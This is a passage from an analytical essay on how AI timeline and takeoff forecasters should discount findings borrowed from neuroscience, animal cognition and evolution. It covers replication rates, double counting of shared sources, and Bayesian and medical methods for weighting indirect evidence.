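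Ahuja and Schmidt's upper limits are hard to reproduce. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Converting a billion years of sunlight at that rate gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the higher of the two limits. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have applied further discounts that they don't specify, and those discounts affect the result more than the choice between a body and a brain. They called the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird" and warned that it leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. Their result is not a good reason to lower the anchor.

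None of this moves Cotra's central date much, because she gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. It matters more to people who treat evolution's computation as a ceiling, on the grounds that this much would surely be enough. But one Earth's worth of evolution may usually fail to produce intelligence. Erdil estimated that allowing for this would raise the anchor by a factor of a million at most. The factor isn't far larger because the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. If only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeded and there were six steps, a simulation that ran about 2,000 times as long as evolution did would have a good chance of success. With three steps, it would have to run about five million times as long as evolution did.

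## How often findings in these sciences hold up

Few forecasters can examine a borrowed finding as closely as Goriely examined the count of 86 billion neurons. The usual substitute is a *base rate*, which is how often findings of the same general kind turn out to be right. Nobody has measured this rate for the findings that AI forecasters borrow. The closest evidence comes from a statistical audit of animal cognition research and a large project that repeated social science studies. Both apply to some borrowed findings much better than to others.

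### Low power in animal cognition

Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues (2025), in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, reanalysed 28 papers, each of which had pooled earlier studies of how animals learn, remember or make decisions. For each topic, they treated the pooled average as the true effect and calculated how likely each study had been to detect it. They then repeated the calculation after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than others. The correction relies on two warning signs: small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and early studies reporting larger effects than later ones.

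| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a single study | 17% | 9% |
| Exaggeration factor of a single study | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Chance that a significant result has the wrong direction | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Power of a pooled analysis | 82% | 45% |

Even before correction, a typical study had only about a one in six chance of detecting the effect it was looking for. The corrected figure of 9% is close to the 5% chance that a study has of finding a "significant" effect where none exists. (The paper's abstract describes the fall from 82% to 45% as a fall in effect size, so anyone who borrows that figure from the abstract will get it wrong.)

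The 28 papers contained 48 pooled averages, of which 31 were statistically significant. After correction for bias, 18 of the 31 no longer were. Those 18 effects could still be real, because the correction has to estimate how much bias there was, and that added uncertainty can be enough to make a real effect lose significance.

Ecology and evolution do somewhat better, with power of 23% before correction and 15% after, and exaggeration factors of 2.5 to 4. Mizuno and colleagues also cite power of 21% for neuroscience and 36% for psychology. These power estimates are all low, but they come from separate studies with their own methods, so small differences between fields mean little.

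The calculation assumes that all studies of a topic measured the same average effect. If an effect is large in some species and absent in others, studies of the first group had more power than the table suggests. The topics are also a poor match for AI forecasting, since most of the 28 papers cover things like how stress, diet or lost sleep affects memory in rodents. One of the few that a forecaster might use is about the idea that social life favours intelligence, which resembles Dunbar's explanation of why hominid brains grew.

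### What researchers in the field expect

Average power is not the same as the share of published results that would replicate. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, show this with a simulation of 40,000 studies. A quarter had 80% power, a quarter 50%, a quarter 20%, and the rest were looking for an effect that didn't exist. Average power was 39%, but if someone repeated all the significant results with the same number of animals, 60% would be significant again. The reason is that well-powered studies produce most of the significant results. In general,

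expected replication rate = average of (power²) / average of power

Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, asked 210 researchers how many of 100 typical studies in their own area would replicate. The median answer was 65 if the replications used the same number of animals as the original studies, and 72 if they used 1,000 animals.

The first number looks too high. The plain mean of Mizuno's corrected power figures is 12%, a little above the headline 9%. If every study had 12% power, only 12% of same-sized repeats would succeed. The formula gives a rate as high as 64% only if about one study in 13 was certain to detect a real effect and all the others tested effects that don't exist. Without the correction for publication bias, the upper limit is 83%. The researchers could therefore be right about their own areas, but only if those areas have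 both little publication bias and a very lucky mix of studies.

The small gain from using 1,000 animals is also odd. If studies are as weak as Mizuno's figures suggest and many of the effects are real, a much larger sample should detect many effects that a small one would miss. Either the respondents underestimate how much small samples matter, or they think most failures would occur because the effect was never real. Still, 73% agreed that some other areas of their field would have a replication crisis if people tried to repeat most of the studies. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, and people worried about reliability may have been more likely to do so.

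### Seven animals at one site

Researchers rarely repeat primate studies, so there is little direct evidence of how often the findings hold up. In *Collaborative open science as a way to reproducibility and new insights*, Altschul, Beran and colleagues (2019) reviewed 574 studies of primate cognition from 2014 to 2019. They found that the median sample was seven animals and that five sites took part in 38% of the studies, and they warned that a lack of replication attempts may make the problems of small samples worse. In the survey of 210 researchers by Farrar and colleagues, 79% disagreed that animal cognition as a whole gets enough replication studies. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* argues that the replication crisis hasn't fully reached ape research despite clear problems with reliability. The shortage of well-known failed replications is therefore weak evidence that the findings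 are reliable.

An animal's test results can depend as much on the test site as on its species. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, looked at a test in which an animal must reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of grabbing straight at it. The median score was 5% for squirrel monkeys in Kyoto and 60% for those in St Andrews. If the two groups had been different species, someone would probably have reported a species difference in self-control. In a simulation, some comparisons between species or groups produced false positives nearly 50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

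This matters for the takeoff debate because arguments about what makes humans special depend on comparing species. A large sample doesn't solve the problem. The best-known comparison of apes with toddlers had 106 chimpanzees, and critics could still attribute part of the gap between the two groups to how the apes had grown up.

### The SCORE project

The best measurements of replication come from the social sciences. SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, sampled claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 of these claims, drawn from 164 papers. It found that 55% of the claims replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The figure was 49% when each paper was counted once.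 The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The figure of about half depends on how success is defined. The team tried 13 definitions, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition combined the old data with the new, so the original positive result counted toward its own confirmation.

The repeats had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original ones, but the true effects were probably much smaller. The median effect fell to roughly two-fifths of its original size, and a study with 99.6% power to detect one effect has only about 45% power to detect an effect two-fifths as large. Many of the failed repeats could therefore have missed real but smaller effects. Some shrinkage was also inevitable because the project chose only positive results, which include more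 chance overestimates than underestimates.

SCORE also tested whether other analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), independent analysts given the data from 100 papers reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. The measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a finding that survives reanalysis may still fail to replicate with new data.

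SCORE used only data on people, so its results are not direct evidence about brains or apes. Success rates in its six disciplines ranged from 43% to 63%, with no clear differences between them, and earlier projects in psychology and cancer biology also found rates of around half. About half is therefore a reasonable first guess for an ordinary positive result in another field, though it may be too high for animal cognition because studies there are so small.

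Findings with stronger original evidence are much more likely to replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates how the chance of replication depends on the *p*-value, the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no effect. A finding with *p* = 0.05, just inside the usual threshold, has a 10% to 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, depending on the field. In experimental economics, the chance is 25% at *p* = 0.05 and 40% at *p* = 0.01, and it reaches 80% only when *p* is below 0.00006.

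A finding can be true even if it is unlikely to replicate. Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that the true effect behind a just-significant result in experimental economics is close to zero. One failed replication of the same size raises that probability only to 21%, while one successful replication lowers it to 2%.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

People can pick out the weaker findings to some extent. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, tested prediction markets and structured group discussions on 3,000 papers. Among the 37 with suitable replications, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. (SCORE's announcement gives 76% and 78%, but those are the best results from several ways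 of scoring.)

Experience may not help much in predicting whether a finding will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) found that beginners and more experienced judges both did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. Vu and Faridani's method uses only the original *p*-values, and its predictions had smaller errors than prediction markets did. This helps forecasters from outside the field, who can look up a *p*-value without knowing the subject.

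Machines have done worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's three automated systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest. Later systems did better, with a median accuracy of 63% in the second round of a public competition (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*). In the third round, only 8 of 15 teams beat the score they would have got by giving every claim a 50% chance (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*). Still, 61% of the claims that the systems rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. That round used only 41 claims, all about health behaviour, and none of these tests covered neuroscience or animal cognition.

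### Where the base rates don't apply

These replication rates all concern positive effects, meaning differences found between groups or relationships found between variables. A neuron count is a measurement whose publication didn't depend on statistical significance, though it can still be wrong because a stain misses some cells or because four brains are too few. Human intelligence evolved only once, so nobody can draw a new sample.

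One animal can be enough to show that its species *can* do something, though not that most members can. A chimpanzee called Megan avoided a trap while getting food from a tube in 80 of 100 trials, a result that would occur by chance in less than one in a billion sets of 100 trials. This showed that a chimpanzee can learn the task. Ayumu's scores likewise showed what one chimpanzee could do. The problem was comparing him with students who hadn't practised.

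Claims that animals can't do something deserve more suspicion than the base rates imply. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84% of titles mentioning a non-significant result presented it as no effect. At 17% power, five studies in six would miss a real effect, so failing to find an ability is weak evidence that animals lack it.

A result can also replicate and still not mean what people think. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition*, gives the example of a 2011 physics experiment in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. A direct replication gave the same result, but physicists suspected the experiment rather than the theory of relativity, and they were right. Researchers who study animal minds have less settled theory to check their results against. An ape that seems to understand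 what another ape is thinking may only be following its gaze, and repeating the experiment would leave the same ambiguity.

Boyle adds that a failed replication is ambiguous too, because the second group of animals may have had different lives from the first. Both results could then be correct, but a forecaster still may not be able to rely on the original one. Arguments about AI often need a claim about chimpanzees in general, and an ability that appears only in animals with a particular upbringing doesn't support one.

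| Borrowed finding | Do the base rates fit? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Birds with more neurons more often invent new ways of feeding | Yes | Whether it holds in other groups of birds |
| Magnetic pulses disrupt Braille reading in blind people | Yes | Whether the pulses affect touch or language |
| Toddlers beat apes on social tasks | Partly | Upbringing, and who ran the tests |
| Rewired ferrets respond to light | Poorly, since the effect was large and the recordings many | What it shows about the rest of the cortex |
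| The human brain has 86 billion neurons | No | Counts by other teams and methods |
| The cortex runs one learning algorithm | No, since this is a theory | Whether rival theories explain the same results |
| Human intelligence evolved once on Earth | No | Observation selection effects |

The base rates apply best to the findings near the top of the table, which matter least to AI forecasts. Arguments for a fast takeoff depend more on the theory that the cortex is uniform and on interpretations of how human intelligence evolved, and nobody has measured how often such interpretations turn out to be right.

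## When several arguments rest on the same source

When nobody knows how reliable a borrowed finding is, it helps to have several findings that support the same conclusion. They help more if they could be wrong independently of each other. Two arguments that use the same study may both fail if the study is wrong, and a hundred articles that copy one number provide no more evidence than the first one.

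### The 100 billion neurons nobody had counted

In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018), Herculano-Houzel explains that the textbook figure of 100 billion neurons lasted so long without a source because "everybody thought that everybody else had already figured this out".

The textbooks agreed, presumably because their authors had taken the number from other textbooks. Suppose the first author was three times as likely to print the number if it was right as if it was wrong. Later authors who copied it would have printed it either way, so each of their textbooks has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who counted the first textbook and three copies as separate evidence would go from even odds to 81:1, when the first textbook justified only 3:1 and the copies justified no further change.

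The textbooks' neuron count was only about 16% too high, but their ratio of glial cells to neurons was wrong by about a factor of ten. The two numbers had looked equally well supported. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* describes a search that found no research behind the large glial counts. Herculano-Houzel suspected that the ratio had encouraged the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. In a survey she ran at a Brazilian science museum, 60% of college-educated respondents believed the myth.

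Careless copying can also make one source look like two that disagree. In 2015, Wikipedia's figures for the brain were 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. In the article it cited, 7,000 was the average for neurons in the neocortex (most of the cortex). The neocortex has roughly 20 billion neurons, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. AI Impacts noticed the apparent error. Anyone who saw both totals might have mistaken them for competing measurements and averaged them.

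People now repeat the figure of 86 billion neurons as freely as the older figure of 100 billion. The newer figure does have a source, a 2009 count based on four brains, but other researchers dispute the average. Even "100 billion" can now be traced to that count. Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that the brain has around 100 billion neurons, but his note cites the 2009 count of 86.1 billion, so he was rounding the new number rather than defending the old one.

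### Which arguments need the neuron counts

People cite Herculano-Houzel's group for three claims that matter to AI: that having more neurons is enough to explain human intelligence, that we can infer how much computation a brain does from its size, and that bird brains show that more than one design can work.

In *Neurons And Intelligence*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander drew two lessons for AI from AI Impacts' 2019 comparison of birds and primates. The first is that researchers have no particular reason to copy the columns of the primate cortex, because bird brains do as well without them. The second is that if AI ever works the way animal brains do, its abilities may grow roughly in line with computing power. Either lesson could be true without the other, but he based both on the same neuron counts.

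The AI Impacts study cites three of Herculano-Houzel's papers and a fourth, about birds, that she co-wrote. It used their neuron counts to decide which bird to compare with which monkey, and those counts came from one macaw, two grey parrots and two monkeys of each species. The larger-brained animals had only about twice as many neurons as the smaller-brained ones. If the method had counted twice as many neurons as birds have, but had been right about monkeys, the study should have paired the macaw with the owl monkey instead of the squirrel monkey. The other half of the study, the reports of how these animals behave in the wild, doesn't depend on her work.

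The conclusion also became firmer as people retold it. Lab Manager's *Why Birds May Not Be Such Bird Brains After All*, an article about the original bird counts, notes that researchers had not yet firmly established how neuron count relates to intelligence. AI Impacts then found that its survey "weakly supports" the idea that birds and primates with similar counts have similar abilities. Summarising her own study in *Primates vs birds*, McCaslin (2019) warned that it was "not a knock-down argument" for many workable designs. In Alexander's version, birds simply do "just as well, neuron for neuron, as we do". Together, the four texts give a forecaster only one set of counts and one survey.

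A source can influence an argument without being cited. Early in April 2018, Richard Ngo argued on his blog that human intelligence differs in kind from that of animals and probably appeared abruptly. By the end of the month, a podcast interview with Herculano-Houzel had changed his views on intelligence (Thinking Complete, 2018). He later wrote about AI takeoff. A reader who compares his opinion with hers can't treat the two as fully independent, even if his later essays don't cite her.

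The claim that scale alone is enough depends most directly on Herculano-Houzel's work. In online debates about AI, people quote her description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. That description rests partly on a comparison in which her group reported that the human brain is only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of our body weight. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* objects that this kind of calculation can give misleading results because it ignores how closely the species are related. Herculano-Houzel also no longer seems to hold the simplest version of the claim, judging by the title of her *Why 16 billion cortical neurons are not enough* (2022).

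Many other texts cite her group without needing the result, or don't cite it at all:

| Text | What it takes from her group | How much depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex on birds and AI | Neuron counts, partly through AI Impacts | Most of the case for both lessons |
| AI Impacts on birds and primates | The counts used to pair the animals | The whole comparison, if the counts are wrong for only one group |
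| Carlsmith on the brain's computing rate | A neuron count, in a note | Very little, since he mainly multiplies synapses and his range spans a factor of 10,000 |
| AI Impacts on the scale of the brain | A neuron count | Nothing in its synapse estimate, which starts from separate studies of the neocortex |
| Cotra on training computation | Nothing directly, since her synapse figures come from Carlsmith | Very little |
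| Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence (2013) | Nothing | Nothing |

Five of Cotra's six anchors (the lifetime, genome and three neural-network anchors) start from Carlsmith's estimate of how fast the brain computes, and together they carry 80% of the weight. If that estimate is badly wrong, all five anchors are wrong too.

Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on any of the neuron counts in the table. He too wrote that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, but he meant their visible anatomy, and he thought most of the difference was "almost certainly algorithmic". Organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so he would have expected evolution to produce humans much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough.

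### One evolution, several arguments

Human intelligence evolved only once, and forecasters have used that event to estimate when AI will arrive, how hard it is to build and how quickly it will improve. Epoch AI explains that Cotra's six anchors are different ways of asking how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom examined whether the event shows that intelligence is easy to produce, and Yudkowsky used it to argue for a fast takeoff.

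These arguments use different facts about the evolution of intelligence, so they have less in common than they seem to. The evolution anchor depends on how long nervous systems have existed and how many animals had them. The argument about difficulty depends on the fact that intelligence evolved at all, which selection effects make hard to interpret. The takeoff argument depends on the pace of evolution over the last few million years, so a new date for a hominid fossil could weaken it without affecting the other two.

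All three arguments rely on a sample of one, and all three assume that what happened under natural selection tells us something about engineering. Someone who checked only the biology could confirm every fact in them and still miss the one way they could all fail together, which is for that assumption to be wrong.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees causes a different kind of double counting. In some arguments about AI, larger brains explain the whole gap, and in others language does. Yudkowsky compared such explanations to investments in a portfolio. If a portfolio split equally between stocks and bonds earned 20%, and the stocks earned 30%, the bonds must have earned 10%. In the same way, the more of the human advantage we attribute to writing or to a larger population, the less is left for better brains to explain.

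He also raised the obvious objection that the causes may depend on one another. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so communication is worth little without the brains to use it. This dependence makes the credit hard to divide, but it doesn't justify crediting each cause with the full gap and then adding up the arguments.

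### Four arguments worked through

Two arguments share a premise if both need the same finding but each adds something of its own. They restate one point if someone who accepts the first would learn nothing from the second. One test is to assume the finding is true and ask whether the second argument still changes anything. Alexander's two lessons for AI share a premise. His claim that bird brains work as well as ours and McCaslin's milder version of it restate one point.

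The difference is large even with modest numbers. A forecaster might give a hypothesis, such as a fast takeoff, a 50% chance and then hear four arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the forecaster treats the arguments as independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the probability to about 99%.

Now suppose that each source has only a 60% chance of being sound, and that an argument from an unsound source counts for nothing. If the four arguments come from four separate sources, any number of them from none to four might be sound:

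| Sound arguments | Chance of this | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 75% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 98.8% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 90%. If all four arguments depend on one source, only two cases are possible. Either the source is sound and every argument counts, or it is unsound and none does:

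0.6 × 98.8% + 0.4 × 50% = 79%

If the four arguments also restate a single point, they are worth one likelihood ratio of 3 even when the source is sound:

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%

So the same four arguments might justify odds of 81:1 or of less than 2:1, depending on how much their sources overlap. Partial overlap gives a result in between. If two sources each support two of the arguments, the probability is 87%, or odds of about 7:1.

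A shared source also limits how far additional arguments can raise the probability. No number of them can raise it above 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, and four arguments already bring it to 79%. One good reason to think the source is sound would raise it more. If the chance that the source is sound rose from 60% to 80%, the probability would rise from 79% to 89%.

The calculations rest on several assumptions. The likelihood ratios multiply only if the arguments are independent of one another, given whether the hypothesis is true and which sources are sound. Whether one source is sound must also be independent of whether the others are, which is doubtful for four studies from one field with the same bad research practices. The 60% is an invented figure for the forecaster's confidence in each source after hearing all four arguments. The calculations use the same figure whether or not the hypothesis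 is true, and this assumption matters more than it appears to.

### When varied evidence is better

The drop from 90% to 79% illustrates what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, the idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind, other things being equal. A single source is unsound 40% of the time, but four separate sources are all unsound only 2.6% of the time.

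The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions. They imagined measuring instruments that may or may not be reliable. In a simple version, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one says "yes" at random with some fixed probability, whatever the truth. Suppose that an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and that an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time. We can then compare two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two:

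| | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instrument, used twice | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 | 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 | 7.3 |
| Two instruments, used once each | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.130 | (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.026 | 5.1 |

Starting from 50%, the single instrument gives 88% and the two instruments give 84%. The less varied evidence wins because an instrument that answers at random would rarely say "yes" twice in a row, so the repeated result is a sign that the instrument works. If *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is how often an unreliable one says "yes", this happens whenever

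2 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) > 1

which requires instruments that are probably unreliable and seldom say "yes" by accident. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar exception when the variety lies in which consequences of the hypothesis people test.

The exception can even reverse the result of the four-argument example if a sound source gives only modest evidence. Suppose each of the four findings had a 90% chance of coming out as it did if the hypothesis is true and the source is sound, and a 30% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio for a sound source is still 3. But four favourable findings would be strong evidence that the source is sound, so the forecaster should no longer keep the probability of that at 60%. The hypothesis then has a probability of 98% with one shared source and 96% with four separate sources.

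The right calculation depends on whether the forecaster would have heard about the findings if they had gone the other way. A laboratory that announces four predictions in advance and gets all four right has earned some trust. Arguments about AI rarely reach a forecaster that way. Instead, somebody who already believes in a fast takeoff picks out findings from the published biology that support it, so the agreement among all four arguments is little evidence about the source's reliability. In that situation the forecaster should keep the 60% unchanged, and the shared source really is worth less.

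The exceptions also depend on unreliable instruments making random mistakes. The philosopher François Claveau pointed out in 2013 that many unreliable sources are biased, so they err in the same direction every time. If an unreliable instrument in the example has a 20% chance of being the kind that always reads "yes", and otherwise always reads "no", a second reading from it adds nothing. The single instrument then gives only 69%, while the two instruments still give 84%.

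Errors in neuron counts are probably systematic rather than random. A stain that misses one kind of neuron will miss it in every brain, so counting more birds by the same method would do little to confirm the earlier counts. A different method would help more, as would evidence from a very different animal. AI Impacts also mentions octopuses, which share no brain structures with birds or mammals, to support the claim that more than one brain design can produce intelligence. The evidence that octopuses are clever comes from their behavior, so it would hold even if every bird count were wrong.

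## How to discount a second-hand finding

Before deciding how far to trust a borrowed finding, a forecaster should check whether the forecast depends on it.

### Whether the finding matters

As with Bostrom's dates, an error in a biological quantity shifts a forecast only by its logarithm. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year and the quantity is wrong by a factor of *k*,

shift in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

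The table uses the growth rate that Cotra and Davidson expected and the faster one since measured.

| Uncertain quantity | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain, 61 to 99 billion | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing rate, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 7 years | 4 years |

In Cotra's neural-network anchors, these shifts are about 1.8 times as long. Even so, the whole dispute over the neuron count changes the forecast by eight months at most, so no method of discounting it is worth the trouble. The brain's computing rate deserves more care.

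The growth rate matters more than either. Getting from the 10²³ FLOP that trained GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra looked for the inputs that mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her model could depend on one or two inputs and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. He mainly meant the falling price of computing and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, but the estimate for algorithmic progress was the one that turned out to be wrong. How well a check like this works depends on the range the forecaster tries for each input.

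In a takeoff forecast, the finding changes a probability instead of a date, so the forecaster can estimate that probability twice, once fully accepting the finding and once leaving it out. If the two estimates are 34% and 30%, there is little point in analyzing the finding further.

### Mixing two forecasts

When a finding does matter, the simplest approach is to average a forecast made with it and one made without it, as in the example of the four arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for reports on catastrophic risks. A report might say that some disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full calculation is

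P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

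Ord and colleagues thought this correction was most useful for tiny probabilities, because a small chance of error barely changes an estimate as large as 10%. But a borrowed finding often has a 30% or greater chance of failing, which is enough to change an ordinary forecast.

People often get the last part of the formula wrong. If a finding turns out to be false, the forecaster goes back to what they would have believed without it, rather than treating it as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

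Ord and colleagues also split "sound" into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. They chose "adequate" because a theory can be wrong but good enough for most purposes, as Newton's mechanics is. Likewise, the estimate of 86 billion neurons may be wrong for people in general but is still adequate for a forecast.

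Statisticians use a similar mixture when they estimate a quantity. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, start from

starting belief = *w* × (original study's estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (a vague guess)

where each part is a spread of possible values and *w* is the trust placed in the original. New data then change *w*, according to which part predicted them better. One of their examples is a psychology experiment which found that people who had just shown they weren't prejudiced were more likely to express prejudice afterwards. The original effect was 0.21. A repeat in Toronto found 0.29 and one at Ashland University found −0.18. If *w* starts at 50%, their formula raises it to 90% after the Toronto result and lowers it to 8% after the Ashland one.

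The vague guess can't be too vague, though. If it allows any value, it predicts nothing in particular, and *w* goes to 100% even when the new data flatly contradict the original.

### Counting it as a smaller study

Another approach treats borrowed data as if there were less of it. The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the data to a power α between 0 and 1:

discounted evidence = (likelihood of the borrowed data)^α

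At α = 0 the data count for nothing, and at α = 1 they count in full. For values in between, *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* treats a study of *n* patients as α × *n* patients. At α = ½, the four brains behind the figure of 86 billion would count as two. A likelihood ratio is discounted by raising it to the power α, so a ratio of 4 becomes 2 at α = ½.

α is hard to choose, and data help surprisingly little. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on a study with an effect of 0.21 and three later repeats. One repeat also found exactly 0.21, but the 95% interval for α still ran from 0.12 to 1, because two studies can't show how much studies of that kind usually differ. A repeat that found 0.44 was more informative and pointed to an α of around 0.05, but its interval still reached 0.62.

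The power prior and the mixture can give very different answers when a finding is striking. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and hears of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 100. The power prior with α = ½ reduces the ratio to 10, which raises the forecast to 91%. A mixture that gives the finding a 50% chance of being sound raises the forecast only to about 75%, and at that chance no finding could raise it further. The mixture is better when a finding either holds or fails, as with the claim that the cortex runs one algorithm. The power prior suits evidence that is real but weaker than it looks, such as a result from seven monkeys.

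### Rigour and relevance

Raising a finding's likelihood to a power below one makes its estimate less certain but doesn't shift it. For example, if a stain misses some neurons, the count will still be too low, however little weight a forecaster gives it.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a way to correct for this in medicine. They separate a study's rigour from its relevance to the question that someone needs to answer:

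1. Write down the question.
2. Describe an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws.
3. Compare the real study with the ideal one to find problems of rigour.
4. Compare the ideal study with the question to find problems of relevance.

Several assessors then estimate how large each problem might be. For instance, they say what effect it could produce if the treatment did nothing at all, and give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the truth as to miss it. For biases that simply add to the result,

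adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected biases

adjusted variance = variance from sampling + variance of each bias

They tried this on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with rhesus-negative blood, who can develop antibodies that harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and the doses and patients varied. The UK's official guidance had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies. Pooling all eight without adjustment gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72%. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The treatment still looked effective, but the variance of the estimate had almost tripled.

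A large sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks the stain used to count neurons in four men's brains missed 5 billion per brain, give or take 8 billion. Correcting for this raises the average from 86 billion to 91 billion and the standard error from 4 billion to 9 billion. If the researchers had used the same stain on a hundred brains, the standard error would still be 8 billion.

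Fixed weights would be quicker, but they don't show which way a study is biased. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. Turner and colleagues criticise quality scores for also not showing the direction of bias, and add that many items on a quality checklist may have nothing to do with bias.

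### Medicine's rule for indirect evidence

Most medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE instead of calculating a discount. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the system's current rule for indirect evidence, meaning studies whose patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question. If the difference is likely to change the result substantially, guideline writers lower the rating by one level, or by two in bad cases.

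A true finding can stop being relevant. In 2020 and 2021, trials found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant arrived with a different spike protein, and in laboratory tests the drugs were much less effective against it. The World Health Organization's panel recommended against using them. Nobody had found a mistake in the trials, but they had tested the drugs against earlier variants that omicron had since replaced.

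A drop of two levels is most common when researchers measure a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about. Calcium and phosphate measurements are a poor guide to whether a kidney patient will break a bone, so evidence based on them drops two levels, while evidence based on bone density might drop one. By this standard, evidence that uses the brain's computing rate as a stand-in for what an AI system can do would probably drop two.

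The rule doesn't always favour direct evidence, though. One review team compared two types of artificial heart valve for patients on dialysis and learned very little about bleeding from the direct studies. But only one type requires long-term blood thinners, so the team turned to trials of a blood thinner in other patients. Even after a deduction for indirectness, this evidence had moderate certainty. A weak measurement of the right thing can be worse than a good measurement of something related, so a forecaster who rejects biology in favour of measuring machines may end up with worse evidence. Guyatt and colleagues add that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none.

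The nearest medical parallel to borrowing from biology is using animal experiments to predict what will happen in people. Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, adapted GRADE for such predictions and judged indirectness twice. They first ask whether the experiments fit the question about animals, and then whether the answer carries over to patients. The rewired-ferret experiments also need to be judged twice, because a forecaster has to generalize from a ferret's auditory cortex to the human cortex, and then from the human cortex to a machine. Hooijmans and colleagues think predicting which animal results will carry over needs more work, and medicine at least has clinical trials to check its predictions against.

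### Shrinking an inflated effect

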